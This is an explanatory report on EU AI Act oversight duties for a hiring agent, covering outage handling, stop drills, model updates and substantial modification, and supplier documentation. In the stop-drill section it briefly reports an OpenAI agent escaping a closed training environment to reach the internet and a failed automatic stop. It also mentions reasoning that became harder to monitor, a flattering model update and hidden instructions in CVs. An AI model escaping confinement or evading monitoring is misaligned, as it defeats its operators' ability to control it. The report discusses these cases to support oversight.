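An outage stops only the model's text, so queued emails still go out and half-finished bookings remain incomplete. The software company should therefore have the orchestration software treat repeated failed calls to the model as a stop order and run the same sequence automatically. The clean-up can't depend on the model, since it may be unavailable.

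BTW Media, a technology news site, notes that customers control their own retries, fallbacks and error handling during an OpenAI outage, and their workflows may fail "closed" or "open". A workflow that fails closed blocks an action when a component is missing, while one that fails open lets it through. If a second model normally checks each rejection before it goes out, a system that fails open will send rejections unchecked during an outage, so the software should fail closed for rejections.

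The fault may also lie several companies away from the employer. In July 2026, BTW Media reported errors in 12 components of OpenAI's programming interface, which OpenAI was trying to fix with an infrastructure provider it did not name. DigitalOcean's *OpenAI Rate Limits Affecting Serverless Inference* describes more than nine hours of errors for agents that reached OpenAI's models through DigitalOcean, a cloud company. The traffic had exceeded OpenAI's usage limits. An employer in this position can do little except wait or do the work by hand.

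An account suspension can last much longer than an outage. The model provider might block the software company over an unpaid invoice or suspected misuse, and if 50 employers share that account, all 50 lose their agent at the same time. A model provider might also withdraw a model at short notice because of a safety problem, without the time to test a replacement that a planned retirement allows. The software company could keep an account with a second model provider, but it should switch automatically only to a model it has tested in the complete agent, because the old cut-off score may not suit an untested replacement.

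The remaining option is for recruiters to review applications manually. At three minutes per application, one night's 400 applications take a recruiter 20 hours. After a four-hour outage, it is usually easiest to wait, but if the account stays blocked for ten working days, 4,000 applications pile up, which would take one person 200 hours, or five full working weeks, to read. The employer therefore needs to know which vacancies close first and who can help. Recruiters also need access to the CVs and hiring criteria without going through the agent, and enough practice to judge applications without a score. Reading a weekly sample with the scores hidden would keep them in practice.

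Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a possible way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require them. A provider whose whole product depends on one hosted model would struggle to explain why it had none.

### Rehearsing and timing the stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a benchmark for speed, stating that the company can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. This figure applies to OpenAI's internal systems, not customers' products, and doesn't include the time needed to cancel emails or release calendar slots. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the mechanism covers the company's research infrastructure and also stops model output if the control system itself fails.

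For the recruitment agent, 35 seconds at 20 emails a minute means about 12 more rejections. But the delay before anyone presses stop usually matters more. If the agent sends $r$ emails a minute, the number that go out between the start of a fault and the end of sending is:

$$E = r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

If the recruiter takes five minutes to notice the fault and two to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds, about 152 emails go out, only about 12 of them during the stop itself. Sending two emails a minute instead of 20 would reduce the total to about 15. The whole batch of 500 would then take a little over four hours, which would make almost no difference to the employer.

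It also fits the advice that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued with five other government agencies in May. In a passage quoted by the software company TinyFish, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when adopting agents.

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At 20 emails a minute, the recruitment agent would have sent all 500 rejections within 25 minutes, long before a stop that slow took effect. A realistic drill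 might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop. Stan also reports that California's governor has told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

The software company can rehearse the technical part without people. It connects the complete agent to a dummy mailbox and calendar, starts a run with 500 invented applications, and triggers the stop at a random moment. It then uses the mail server's log, not the agent's report, to record when the last email reached the mailbox and when the list for the recruiter was complete. In some runs, the company should cut the connection to the model instead of pressing the button. After each run, it restarts the agent and checks that no applicant receives a second email.

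Ten successful runs prove little, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. As with the tests of complete runs, it would be better to do about 300 and to stop the agent at different moments. The tests are automatic, so the company can repeat them whenever it changes the framework, the model or a tool. It should report the slowest stop as well as the average.

The employer has to rehearse the human part with its own staff, perhaps twice a year and at least once outside office hours. The organiser plants a visible fault in a test run and times how long staff take to notice it, press stop and begin manual work. The usual recruiter should sometimes be absent, because a real fault may occur while they are on holiday.

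Such a drill also shows whether anyone feels entitled to stop the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares halting rules across laws and frameworks, including a rule from NIST, the US standards institute, that calls for assigned responsibilities as well as mechanisms for deactivating a system. If the recruiter spends 20 minutes looking for a manager to approve the stop, the employer should change its rules so that any overseer can stop the agent first and explain afterwards.

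## Updates to the underlying model and the rule on substantial modification

The software company's accuracy tests, stop drills and instructions apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the model provider replaces the model three months later, the recruiter is overseeing an agent that nobody has tested. Article 14 doesn't mention updates. The Act deals with them mainly through the rule on substantial modification, under which a sufficiently serious change makes the agent a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

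### How a hosted model changes

The agent's software calls a model by name, and some names are aliases for the newest version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI changed the model behind the alias "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026. OpenAI plans to update this alias regularly and recommends other models for production use. Google Cloud also offers aliases that move to the newest stable model automatically. A software company that calls an alias can therefore get a different model without changing its own code.

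A model snapshot, which is a fixed and named version, avoids this. The model provider releases new snapshots, and the software company decides when to adopt one. But an alias can be hard to recognise, because Google Cloud's documentation from May 2026 uses the name "gemini-2.5-pro" for both a stable model and the alias that points to it.

Even if the model snapshot is fixed, the model provider may change the safety filters that check prompts and answers. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and other companies, promises that the weights and interfaces of its generally available models stay fixed and that security patches don't affect outputs. The promise doesn't mention filters. A stricter filter might block a nurse's CV because it mentions treating overdoses, but leave the scores of all other CVs unchanged.

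Model providers eventually retire hosted snapshots. Requests to a retired snapshot fail, so the software company can postpone an update only until then. Only a company that runs an open-weight model on machines it controls can keep the same version indefinitely.

### How long a version lasts

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. For preview versions of Google's Gemini models, the minimum is two weeks, according to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The entries for Microsoft and Google Cloud below reflect their policies in May 2026.

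| Host | Minimum notice of retirement | Preview models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants | As little as 2 weeks | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No separate period | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | 60 days; the date is normally known from launch, 18 months ahead | 30 days | Two versions of GPT-4o: retirement on 31 March 2026 |
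| Google Cloud | No stated minimum; the date follows the release of the next stable version | 2 weeks through the Gemini API | Gemini 2.0 Flash: release in February 2025, retirement on 1 June 2026 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 instead of six, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although neither resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI gives as examples. Retirement dates can also differ by host. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer points out that one Google page gave no shutdown date for that model while another gave 20 October 2026.

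These periods are short compared with the life of a hiring product. Anthropic publishes dates before which it does not expect to retire its current models. The latest is 9 November 2027, about three weeks before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment. A software company that tests its agent on a Claude model today may therefore have to replace the model before Article 14 applies.

Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining self-service customers can't create new ones. A software company that has fine-tuned an OpenAI model on hiring data may be unable to fine-tune the successor.

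Microsoft lets customers set a standard deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade only when the old version retires, or to never upgrade and stop working at retirement. When the two GPT-4o versions retired in March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation. For a recruitment agent, the no-upgrade setting is the safest because an error message delays a night's work, while an automatic upgrade lets an untested model assess 400 applicants.

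Testing time can also be shorter than the notice period. Microsoft makes a replacement available about 90 days before retirement on its global service, but only about 30 days before retirement in regions where customers reserve capacity. If the employer insists on processing within one region, the software company may have only about a month to test the replacement.

### Evidence that updates change behaviour

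*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of code answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Critics rightly objected that a change in formatting is not a loss of ability, but it is still a serious problem for software that needs a bare number and gets one wrapped in text.

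In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A software company could miss a similar problem in a hiring agent if it looks only at average scores.

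The name experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since GPT-3.5-turbo and later models had different biases. It is weak evidence about the change from one snapshot to the next, because those models differ by far more than one update. An update can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor while its abilities improve, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

One business that uses a Gemini model's output as a strict decision criterion writes in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that even minor changes in that output pose a serious risk to its whole system. It built the system on a preview version, which Google advises businesses not to do.

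### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification by four elements:

1. There is a change to an AI system.
2. It comes after the system went on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
4. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

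The first two elements are easy to apply. The model is a component of the agent, so replacing it changes the agent even if the orchestration software stays the same.

The third element gives the software company some control, because the company writes the assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice, since it determines in advance how the companies in the value chain share the burden of reassessment. A company might be tempted to write that it "will update the model from time to time" and treat every later model as foreseen.

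That should not be enough, because a conformity assessment shows that a system meets the requirements, and nobody can show this for a model that doesn't exist yet. The company can, however, set limits for the next model in advance and describe the tests it will use to enforce them. Annex IV supports this approach, because it requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the means of keeping the system compliant.

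Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception fits an agent that adjusts its scoring to recruiters' corrections within fixed limits, but it fits a hosted model badly, because a snapshot doesn't learn from the recruiter and the model provider replaces it with another.

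The words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) apply to every high-risk system, not only learning systems, so the software company can rely on the definition itself and doesn't need the exception.

The fourth element is the hardest because a change can "affect" compliance without causing a breach. Read literally, the word also covers improvements. Schnurr compares it with the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, where the test is whether the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. This narrower reading makes more sense for updates, since the literal one could encourage a company to keep a worse model to avoid paperwork. Even then, a company can't know that the risk is unchanged until it has tested the new version.

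Small changes can add up. If each of four updates raises the rejection rate by two percentage points, the share of applicants who pass falls from 35% to 27%, even if no single update looked alarming. Schnurr suggests that authorities could require periodic checks of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but acknowledges the extra burden. The software company can do much of this checking itself by comparing each new snapshot with both the previous one and the version it originally assessed. It should save the original version's answers on its test applications, because it can't rerun a retired model.

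Providers of recruitment systems carry out the new assessment themselves, so they don't have to wait for an outside body. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. Older systems come under the high-risk rules if their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A forced change of model in 2028 could therefore bring an older recruitment agent under Article 14 for the first time.

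The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but they were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026 and do not appear to have come out by early December. The closest official guidance is for another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose definition of substantial modification has the same structure. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces this guidance for manufacturers. According to Schnurr, the test in the draft guidance was whether a software update introduces new threats or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The same method works for hiring, but with different thresholds, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers cybersecurity rather than discrimination.

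### Four changes to the recruitment agent

If the software company installs a security patch for a code library in the orchestration software, this is normally not a substantial modification, because the Blue Guide allows software updates to count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The company should still rerun its stop drill, because a patch to an agent framework might change how the framework cancels a run. A patch against hidden instructions in CVs needs more testing, since it changes the text that the model reads.

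A new snapshot with the same average accuracy is harder to classify. The change was foreseen if the original assessment planned for new snapshots and set limits on results by group, types of error and recruiters' detection rates, and the new snapshot stays within all of them. If the assessment set a limit only on average accuracy, the company can't assume from equal accuracy alone that the change isn't a substantial modification. The new snapshot may reject more people with career breaks and fewer people with short CVs, which would affect compliance even if the average stays the same.

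Switching to another model provider is very probably a substantial modification unless the company tested the new model in the complete agent as part of the original assessment. Roy and colleagues found in tests that a cut-off score or a defence against hidden instructions that suits one model may fail with another. Switching models is comparable to a change of software architecture, which Recital 128 gives as an example of a change that may affect compliance. The same reasoning applies to a backup model that takes over during an outage.

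A new tool can affect compliance even if none of the system's scores change. Suppose the company lets the agent send text messages. If the approval screen holds only emails, the agent can now reject Marta by text before the recruiter sees her file. As an example of a change that may affect compliance, Schnurr gives added functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. A tool that only reads a second calendar is much less likely to affect compliance. If the new tool lets the agent assess existing staff for promotion, the system's intended purpose changes too.

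### Who is responsible when the model provider made the change

Suppose the software company's system calls the model through an alias, and the model provider switches that alias to a new version that rejects more applicants. Under Article 25(1)(b), as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, that might include the model provider.

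This reading would make the model provider the agent's provider, which is odd because it changed one model for thousands of customers and may not know that the recruitment agent exists. The software company would stop being the provider under Article 25(2), although it alone controls the screens, the approval step and the instructions. A better reading is that the model provider changed its own model and the software company let that change into the agent. The software company chose the alias, and Article 17 requires it to have procedures for managing modifications. It therefore has to test the result and, if the change is substantial, carry out the new assessment. A contract may entitle it to notice or compensation, but doesn't transfer the duty.

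The answer may differ if the agent runs in the employer's own cloud account, where an administrator might switch on automatic upgrades without telling the software company. The employer would then have made the change, and if it is substantial, the employer could become the system provider. The software company can reduce this risk by configuring the orchestration software to run only on model versions the company has approved.

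Schnurr notes that the Act provides little guidance on how companies should notify each other of modifications and does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A software company might therefore discover a change only through its own monitoring, such as having the agent score 50 invented applications every night.

### How oversight can fail while accuracy holds

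Recruiters learn where an agent makes mistakes and check those areas more carefully, but an update can change where the mistakes occur. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that a more accurate version can make a person and an AI system perform worse together if its new errors fall where the person had learned to trust the old version.

Suppose the old version of the recruitment agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications, 40 of them in scanned CVs. The instructions tell recruiters to read every scanned CV, so they catch 90% of the errors there but only 20% of the rest. The new snapshot also makes 50 errors, but only 10 are in scanned CVs, and the other 40 concern foreign degrees:

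| | Errors in scanned CVs | Other errors | Caught by recruiters | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 10 | 36 + 2 = 38 | 12 |
| New snapshot | 10 | 40 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 33 |

Both versions are 95% accurate, but the number of errors that reach applicants has almost tripled. The recruiters are as careful as before, but the instructions they follow are no longer right.

The requirements covered by the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) include human oversight under Article 14 as well as accuracy under Article 15. A change that makes oversight much less effective therefore affects compliance even if accuracy stays the same. The company could correct the problem with new instructions and training, but only if it knows where the new errors are.

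### Comparing two versions on the same applications

The software company can run the old and new snapshots on the same 1,000 past applications, with email and calendar disconnected. These contain personal data, so the company needs a lawful basis for using them. Suppose the old version accepted 350 applicants and rejected 650, and the new one changes 40 decisions:

| | New snapshot accepts | New snapshot rejects |
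|---|---|---|
| Old version accepts | 320 | 30 |
| Old version rejects | 10 | 640 |

Rejections rise from 650 to 670, or by 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, which the company already uses for pairs of CVs, looks only at the 40 changed decisions:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|30-10|-1)^2}{30+10} = \frac{361}{40} \approx 9.0$$

This is well above the 3.84 needed at the 5% level. If the two versions were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. The 95% interval for the rise in rejections is:

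$$0.02 \pm \frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{40-\frac{20^2}{1000}} \approx 0.020 \pm 0.012$$

The true rise is probably between 0.8 and 3.2 points. If the company had treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 1,000 people, the interval would have been about −2 to +6 points, and the change would have looked like noise. Nightly monitoring would probably miss it too, because a pass rate of 33% is well inside the usual range of 28% to 42%.

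Some of the 40 decisions may have changed only because a model's answers vary between calls. This random variation changes decisions equally in both directions on average, so it doesn't explain the imbalance, but it makes the versions look more different than they are. The company can measure the variation by running the old version twice, but can't always reduce it, since Anthropic no longer lets customers set the temperature on newer Claude models.

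The test also doesn't show which version is right, but a recruiter can read all 40 files in two hours, at three minutes each. If 20 of the changes correct an error and 20 introduce one, accuracy is unchanged. The company should then check which applicants the changes affect. If 12 of the 30 new rejections are of applicants with career breaks, who make up 10% of all applicants, that is four times their share and a good reason not to release the snapshot.

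Lowering the cut-off until 35% pass again would restore the number of successful applicants, but they would not be the same people. Schnurr points out that adjusting a cut-off can itself change a system's risk profile. The company would have to repeat the comparison with the new cut-off.

Finding a statistically significant change is also different from exceeding a limit. Suppose the original assessment allowed the rejection rate to rise by at most 3 points. The measured rise is 2 points, but the interval reaches 3.2, so the test hasn't shown that the new snapshot stays within the limit. With 2,000 applications and the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.1 to 2.9, and the snapshot would pass on this measure.

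### An update procedure

The software company should call a fixed snapshot, turn off automatic upgrades and test each suitable successor when it appears, without waiting for a retirement notice. If it does wait, 60 days are enough only with a fairly strict timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Notice of retirement arrives |
| 1–7 | Regression test, meaning a rerun of the earlier tests to find anything that has got worse |
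| 8–21 | Trial beside the old version |
| 22–30 | Planted-error test with recruiters; decision on whether the change is substantial |
| 31–41 | New assessment if needed; revised instructions; notice to employers and overseers |
| 42 | Switch to the new snapshot |
| 43–60 | Return to the old snapshot still possible |

In the trial, both versions score the same incoming applications, but only the old version's decisions take effect. At 400 applications a night, a two-week trial produces 5,600 comparisons, including about 560 for applicants with career breaks. The common alternative, an A/B test, would give a random half of applicants the new version's decisions, exposing real people to an agent whose assessment isn't finished. Schnurr warns that such a test may count as deploying the modified system and so trigger the rules on substantial modification. The Act's exemption for testing before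 marketing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and it is not entirely clear whether a trial in which the new version's decisions don't take effect counts as such a test. The company should settle this before it uses live applications.

Recruiters then need to know how their work has changed. A message that the agent "now uses an improved model" would probably make them less careful. A useful notice might read: "From Monday, the agent misses fewer qualifications in scanned CVs, but it more often overlooks degrees from outside the EU. Open every CV with a foreign degree before you release a rejection." A few real examples of the new errors would help, because recruiters have had months to get used to the old ones. The employer should be able to postpone the switch by a few days if its recruiters haven't read the notice.

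It is fairer to finish open vacancies on the old version if time allows. Otherwise two people with the same CV could get different answers for the same job because one applied before the update and the other after it.

To go back, the company has to restore the old prompt, cut-off score and instructions along with the old snapshot, because the old model with a new cut-off is a third version that nobody has tested. The company can do this only until the model provider retires the old snapshot, so switching on day 42 leaves 18 days to discover a problem, while switching on day 58 leaves two.

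OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model at shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, which can leave no time for these steps. In that case, the software company should keep the agent from sending any rejections until the tests on the replacement are finished, and the employer's recruiters will have to read the applications themselves.

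## What the model provider must supply

A software company with 60 days to replace its model needs to know how the successor differs, and the model provider usually knows this best. The AI Act provides three ways to get this information. Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and Article 25(2) requires a company to help when someone else has turned its system into a high-risk one. Article 53 already applies, but for recruitment, both parts of Article 25 apply only from 2 December 2027, with the other high-risk rules.

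### What every customer gets

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must contain at least the items in Annex XII. It must also give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. For the recruitment agent's provider, those duties will include human oversight under Article 14.

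In an FAQ on its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission says that providers must supply this documentation proactively and keep it up to date. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so a software company that uses one of these models may receive nothing until four months before Article 14 applies to its product.

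The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists mostly what an engineer needs to connect the model, including its intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. The model provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated that data. The list does not include test results, known failures or results for particular groups. Evaluation results belong in separate documentation, which the authorities receive on request.

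Some commentary says that system providers will receive more information than this. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares the documentation to a model card, a standard summary that covers known failures and benchmark results for subgroups. Teichmann concludes that system providers receive the information they need, and also says that Article 53 requires model providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase appears in neither Article 53 nor Annex XII.

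The July 2025 Code of Practice, which model providers can sign voluntarily, goes further than the annex. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, introduced by Oliver and Bommasani as chair and vice-chair, commits signatories to publishing a contact point for system providers. Signatories must also provide any additional information a system provider requests and needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. In the 60-day timetable for replacing a model, a question sent on day 0 might not be answered until halfway through the two-week trial.

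Signatories must also update the documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. The software company should save each edition it receives so that it can compare editions when the model changes.

Under the Code's documentation form, customers get a range for the number of parameters, while the AI Office can ask for the exact figure. Only the authorities receive the reasons for the main design choices and a description of the training, including what it was meant to optimise. A national authority that examines the recruitment agent may therefore learn more about its model than the company that sells the agent. This matters for oversight because a model trained to produce answers people like may also write reasons that appeal to recruiters.

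Following the Code doesn't prove that a model provider has supplied enough. The European Parliament's research service notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance and that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### Annex XII and the five abilities

Comparing the annex with Article 14(4) shows what a recruiter would lack if the model provider supplied only the listed items:

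| Ability of the overseer | What Annex XII provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Intended tasks, input limits, type and origin of training data | Test results, known failures, results by language or group |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Nothing specific | How often wrong answers sound certain, results of tests with users |
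| (c) Interpret the output | Format of the output | Whether the reasoning text is complete or a summary, evidence that stated reasons match causes |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | How the model interacts with outside software | Whether a customer can hold the actions of tools that the model provider runs |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Technical means of integration | How to cancel a running request, what happens to abandoned sessions |

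The gaps at (d) and (e) matter little while the software company runs the tools itself. The gap at (a) is more serious. The company can measure how often the agent misreads a CV, but finding every weakness by testing takes much longer than starting from a list of known ones.

There is a good argument that Article 53 requires model providers to list the failures they already know about. Annex XII is expressly a minimum, and a model's release date and architecture are not enough to give a good understanding of its limitations. A model provider could answer that the European Commission's *Recital 101* page refers to "proportionate" transparency measures, and that it cannot prepare separate documentation for every use of its model. That is a reasonable objection to a request for tests on German CVs, but a much weaker one to a request for failures the provider has already found and recorded.

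### The written agreement

Article 25(4), in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in writing the necessary "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". These must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the system provider to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of what a supplier might provide. This was mostly a clarification, because the paragraph's exception for open-source components already did not apply to general-purpose models, which implies that the duty covered them.

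The duty to sign an agreement binds both the model provider and the company that builds on its model. A small software company that can't get its model provider to sign is itself in breach, however reasonable its requests were.

Article 25(2) is more specific. As amended, it requires help that includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation, where relevant. But it binds only the first provider of an AI *system* that another company has made high-risk or taken over in one of the other ways in Article 25(1). It would help a company that built a hiring tool on a general assistant, but not the software company in the running example, which calls a model directly rather than building on another company's AI system.

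The list is still a sensible guide to what an agreement under Article 25(4) should contain, since both paragraphs are meant to let a system provider comply. But it is not a binding minimum, because Parliament and the Council amended both paragraphs at the same time and put the list in only one of them.

The most detailed study of Article 25(4) is by Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a June paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Schnurr proposes that a supplier should at least provide any information that is relevant to compliance and that the system provider cannot reasonably find out for itself. He also proposes that each request should relate to a specific duty, and that the system provider may ask more about an input the more it shapes the system's risks. In the recruitment agent, the model influences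 every score, so the system provider may ask the model provider far more questions than it may ask the calendar supplier.

The paper works out categories of information for six other duties but leaves human oversight for later work. Several of its categories would help an overseer all the same:

- For accuracy, it suggests that suppliers report how performance varies between inputs and over time, and what might make it worse.
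- For record-keeping, it suggests that they disclose whether they keep logs that the system provider can't see, and share the relevant ones.
- For serious incidents, it suggests that they also report incidents in other systems that use the same input.

Reports from the model provider about faults in other vendors' tools could save a recruiter weeks. If another vendor's hiring tool starts to overlook foreign degrees after an update, the provider may hear of it long before the software company finds the same fault in its own agent.

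### Can a model provider opt out?

If a model provider's terms clearly forbid every high-risk use, Article 25(2) removes its duty to help. Article 25(4) has no such exception, and lawmakers didn't add one when they rewrote both paragraphs in 2026, according to the amending text in the Future of Life Institute's edition. This is a strong reason to think that the opt-out doesn't extend to Article 25(4).

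Schnurr nevertheless wants suppliers to be able to exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, duties designed for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services whose suppliers don't know where their products end up. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses, or that knew of such a use under an existing contract and accepted it.

The wording of Article 25(4) and Schnurr's proposal mostly lead to the same result in practice. The article doesn't require a model provider to accept every customer. If the provider's terms forbid hiring tools and the software company builds one anyway, the company breaks its contract and has no agreement under Article 25(4). But the provider should not be able to forbid hiring tools in its terms while presenting a recruitment vendor as a success story on its website. If it does, it is supplying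 a model for a high-risk system and owes the cooperation that Article 25(4) requires.

If the model provider's terms allow a high-risk use on conditions rather than banning it, the provider has accepted that use, so the duty to cooperate should apply. For example, the terms might allow hiring tools only if a person reviews every rejection. The software company would then also have to build an approval step that Article 14 doesn't always require.

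Schnurr's proposal is weaker where it would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contractual relationship "concerning that system". Many small vendors are likely to sign up online under standard terms that don't name any product, and a model provider could argue that such a contract doesn't concern any specific system. That reading would exclude the vendors with the least bargaining power. The Act requires only that the supplier's model is "used or integrated" in a high-risk system.

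The software company can avoid much of this dispute by telling the model provider in writing that it is building a high-risk recruitment agent. The model provider might then close the account, but it is better to find that out before the first sale. A ban on high-risk use doesn't remove the model provider's duty under Article 53, because that duty doesn't depend on what the customer builds.

### Open-source models

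The Act's two exceptions for open-source work don't match. Article 53(2) frees the provider of an open-source model from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components, but expressly not general-purpose models:

| What the software company uses | Documentation under Article 53(1)(b) | Written agreement under Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
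| Closed model | Required | Required |
| Open-source model without systemic risk | Not required | Required on the wording |
| Open-source model with systemic risk | Required | Required on the wording |
| Open-source agent framework | Not applicable | Not required |

The second row has an odd result for a research group that puts a model online for anyone to download. The group doesn't have to document the model for system providers, yet it appears to need a written agreement with each provider that uses the model in a high-risk system, even though it may not know who those providers are.

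One way to reconcile the rules is to read "supplies" in Article 25(4) as requiring some dealings between the two parties. Schnurr's requirement of a direct contract would have a similar effect. An anonymous download would then create no duty to negotiate, but a model provider that sold hosting or support for its open model would have to sign an agreement. This reading is sensible, but it fits the wording poorly because the lawmakers deliberately kept general-purpose models within the paragraph.

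The documentation exception also has strict conditions. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution, so a model with downloadable weights but a restrictive licence doesn't qualify. The provider must publish the weights and information on architecture and usage, and the Commission's FAQ adds that the release must be "without monetisation". The exception excludes models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier fine-tuning example, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall just below that threshold.

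### What trade secrets protect

Article 25(5) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 sets out when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and doesn't require any disclosure, so the reference to it may well be a mistake for paragraph 4.

Read literally, paragraph 5 gives a model provider no protection for secrets when it negotiates under Article 25(4). Lawmakers could have changed this in 2026 but didn't. However, Schnurr points to Recital 88, under which suppliers' cooperation should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. General trade-secret law also still applies. A court would probably protect secrets under paragraph 4 too.

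That protection should rarely justify withholding information about a model's failures. A confidentiality agreement can protect a secret while letting the customer use it. Weights and source code can stay with the model provider, because the recruiter doesn't need them. A finding that the model often loses text from two-column CVs doesn't reveal how to build the model. Schnurr notes that suppliers may consider performance data commercially sensitive. It's fair to keep such data from competitors for that reason, but it's a poor reason to withhold it from a customer whose product decides who gets an interview.

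Schnurr suggests choosing the channel according to how sensitive the information is. General facts could be public, and more sensitive ones could go to the system provider in confidence. The most sensitive, such as security weaknesses, could go to an authority or a trusted third party that checks them. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this last channel, since the duty is owed to the system provider.

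A recruiter overseeing the system can't watch for a weakness that only a third party, such as an authority, knows about. The third party would at least have to tell the software company what to do, for instance to keep the agent away from a certain file type, even if it kept the reason secret.

A confidentiality agreement can cause a similar problem. If it forbids the software company to tell anyone about a failure disclosed to it, the company can't warn employers in the instructions for use. The agreement therefore has to let the company pass on the information that overseers and authorities need.

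### Cloud hosts and tools found at runtime

Article 25(4) is easiest to apply when two companies deal directly with each other. The CERRE paper describes three arrangements in which they don't.

In the first case, a high-risk system runs on one company's general-purpose system, which in turn uses another company's model. The paper's example of the general-purpose system is Microsoft's Copilot, built on OpenAI's models. In the second, a cloud company hosts the model, and the customer may fine-tune it on data from a specialist supplier and connect it to sources that change daily. In the third, an agent coordinates other agents, each with its own model, and calls web services while it runs.

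Schnurr compares two ways of getting information through these chains. In a bilateral arrangement, the system provider makes an agreement with every supplier, including those it has never dealt with. In a sequential one, it makes agreements only with its direct suppliers, and each of them gets what is needed from its own suppliers. Schnurr admits that the wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, but recommends the sequential one because a system provider can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify.

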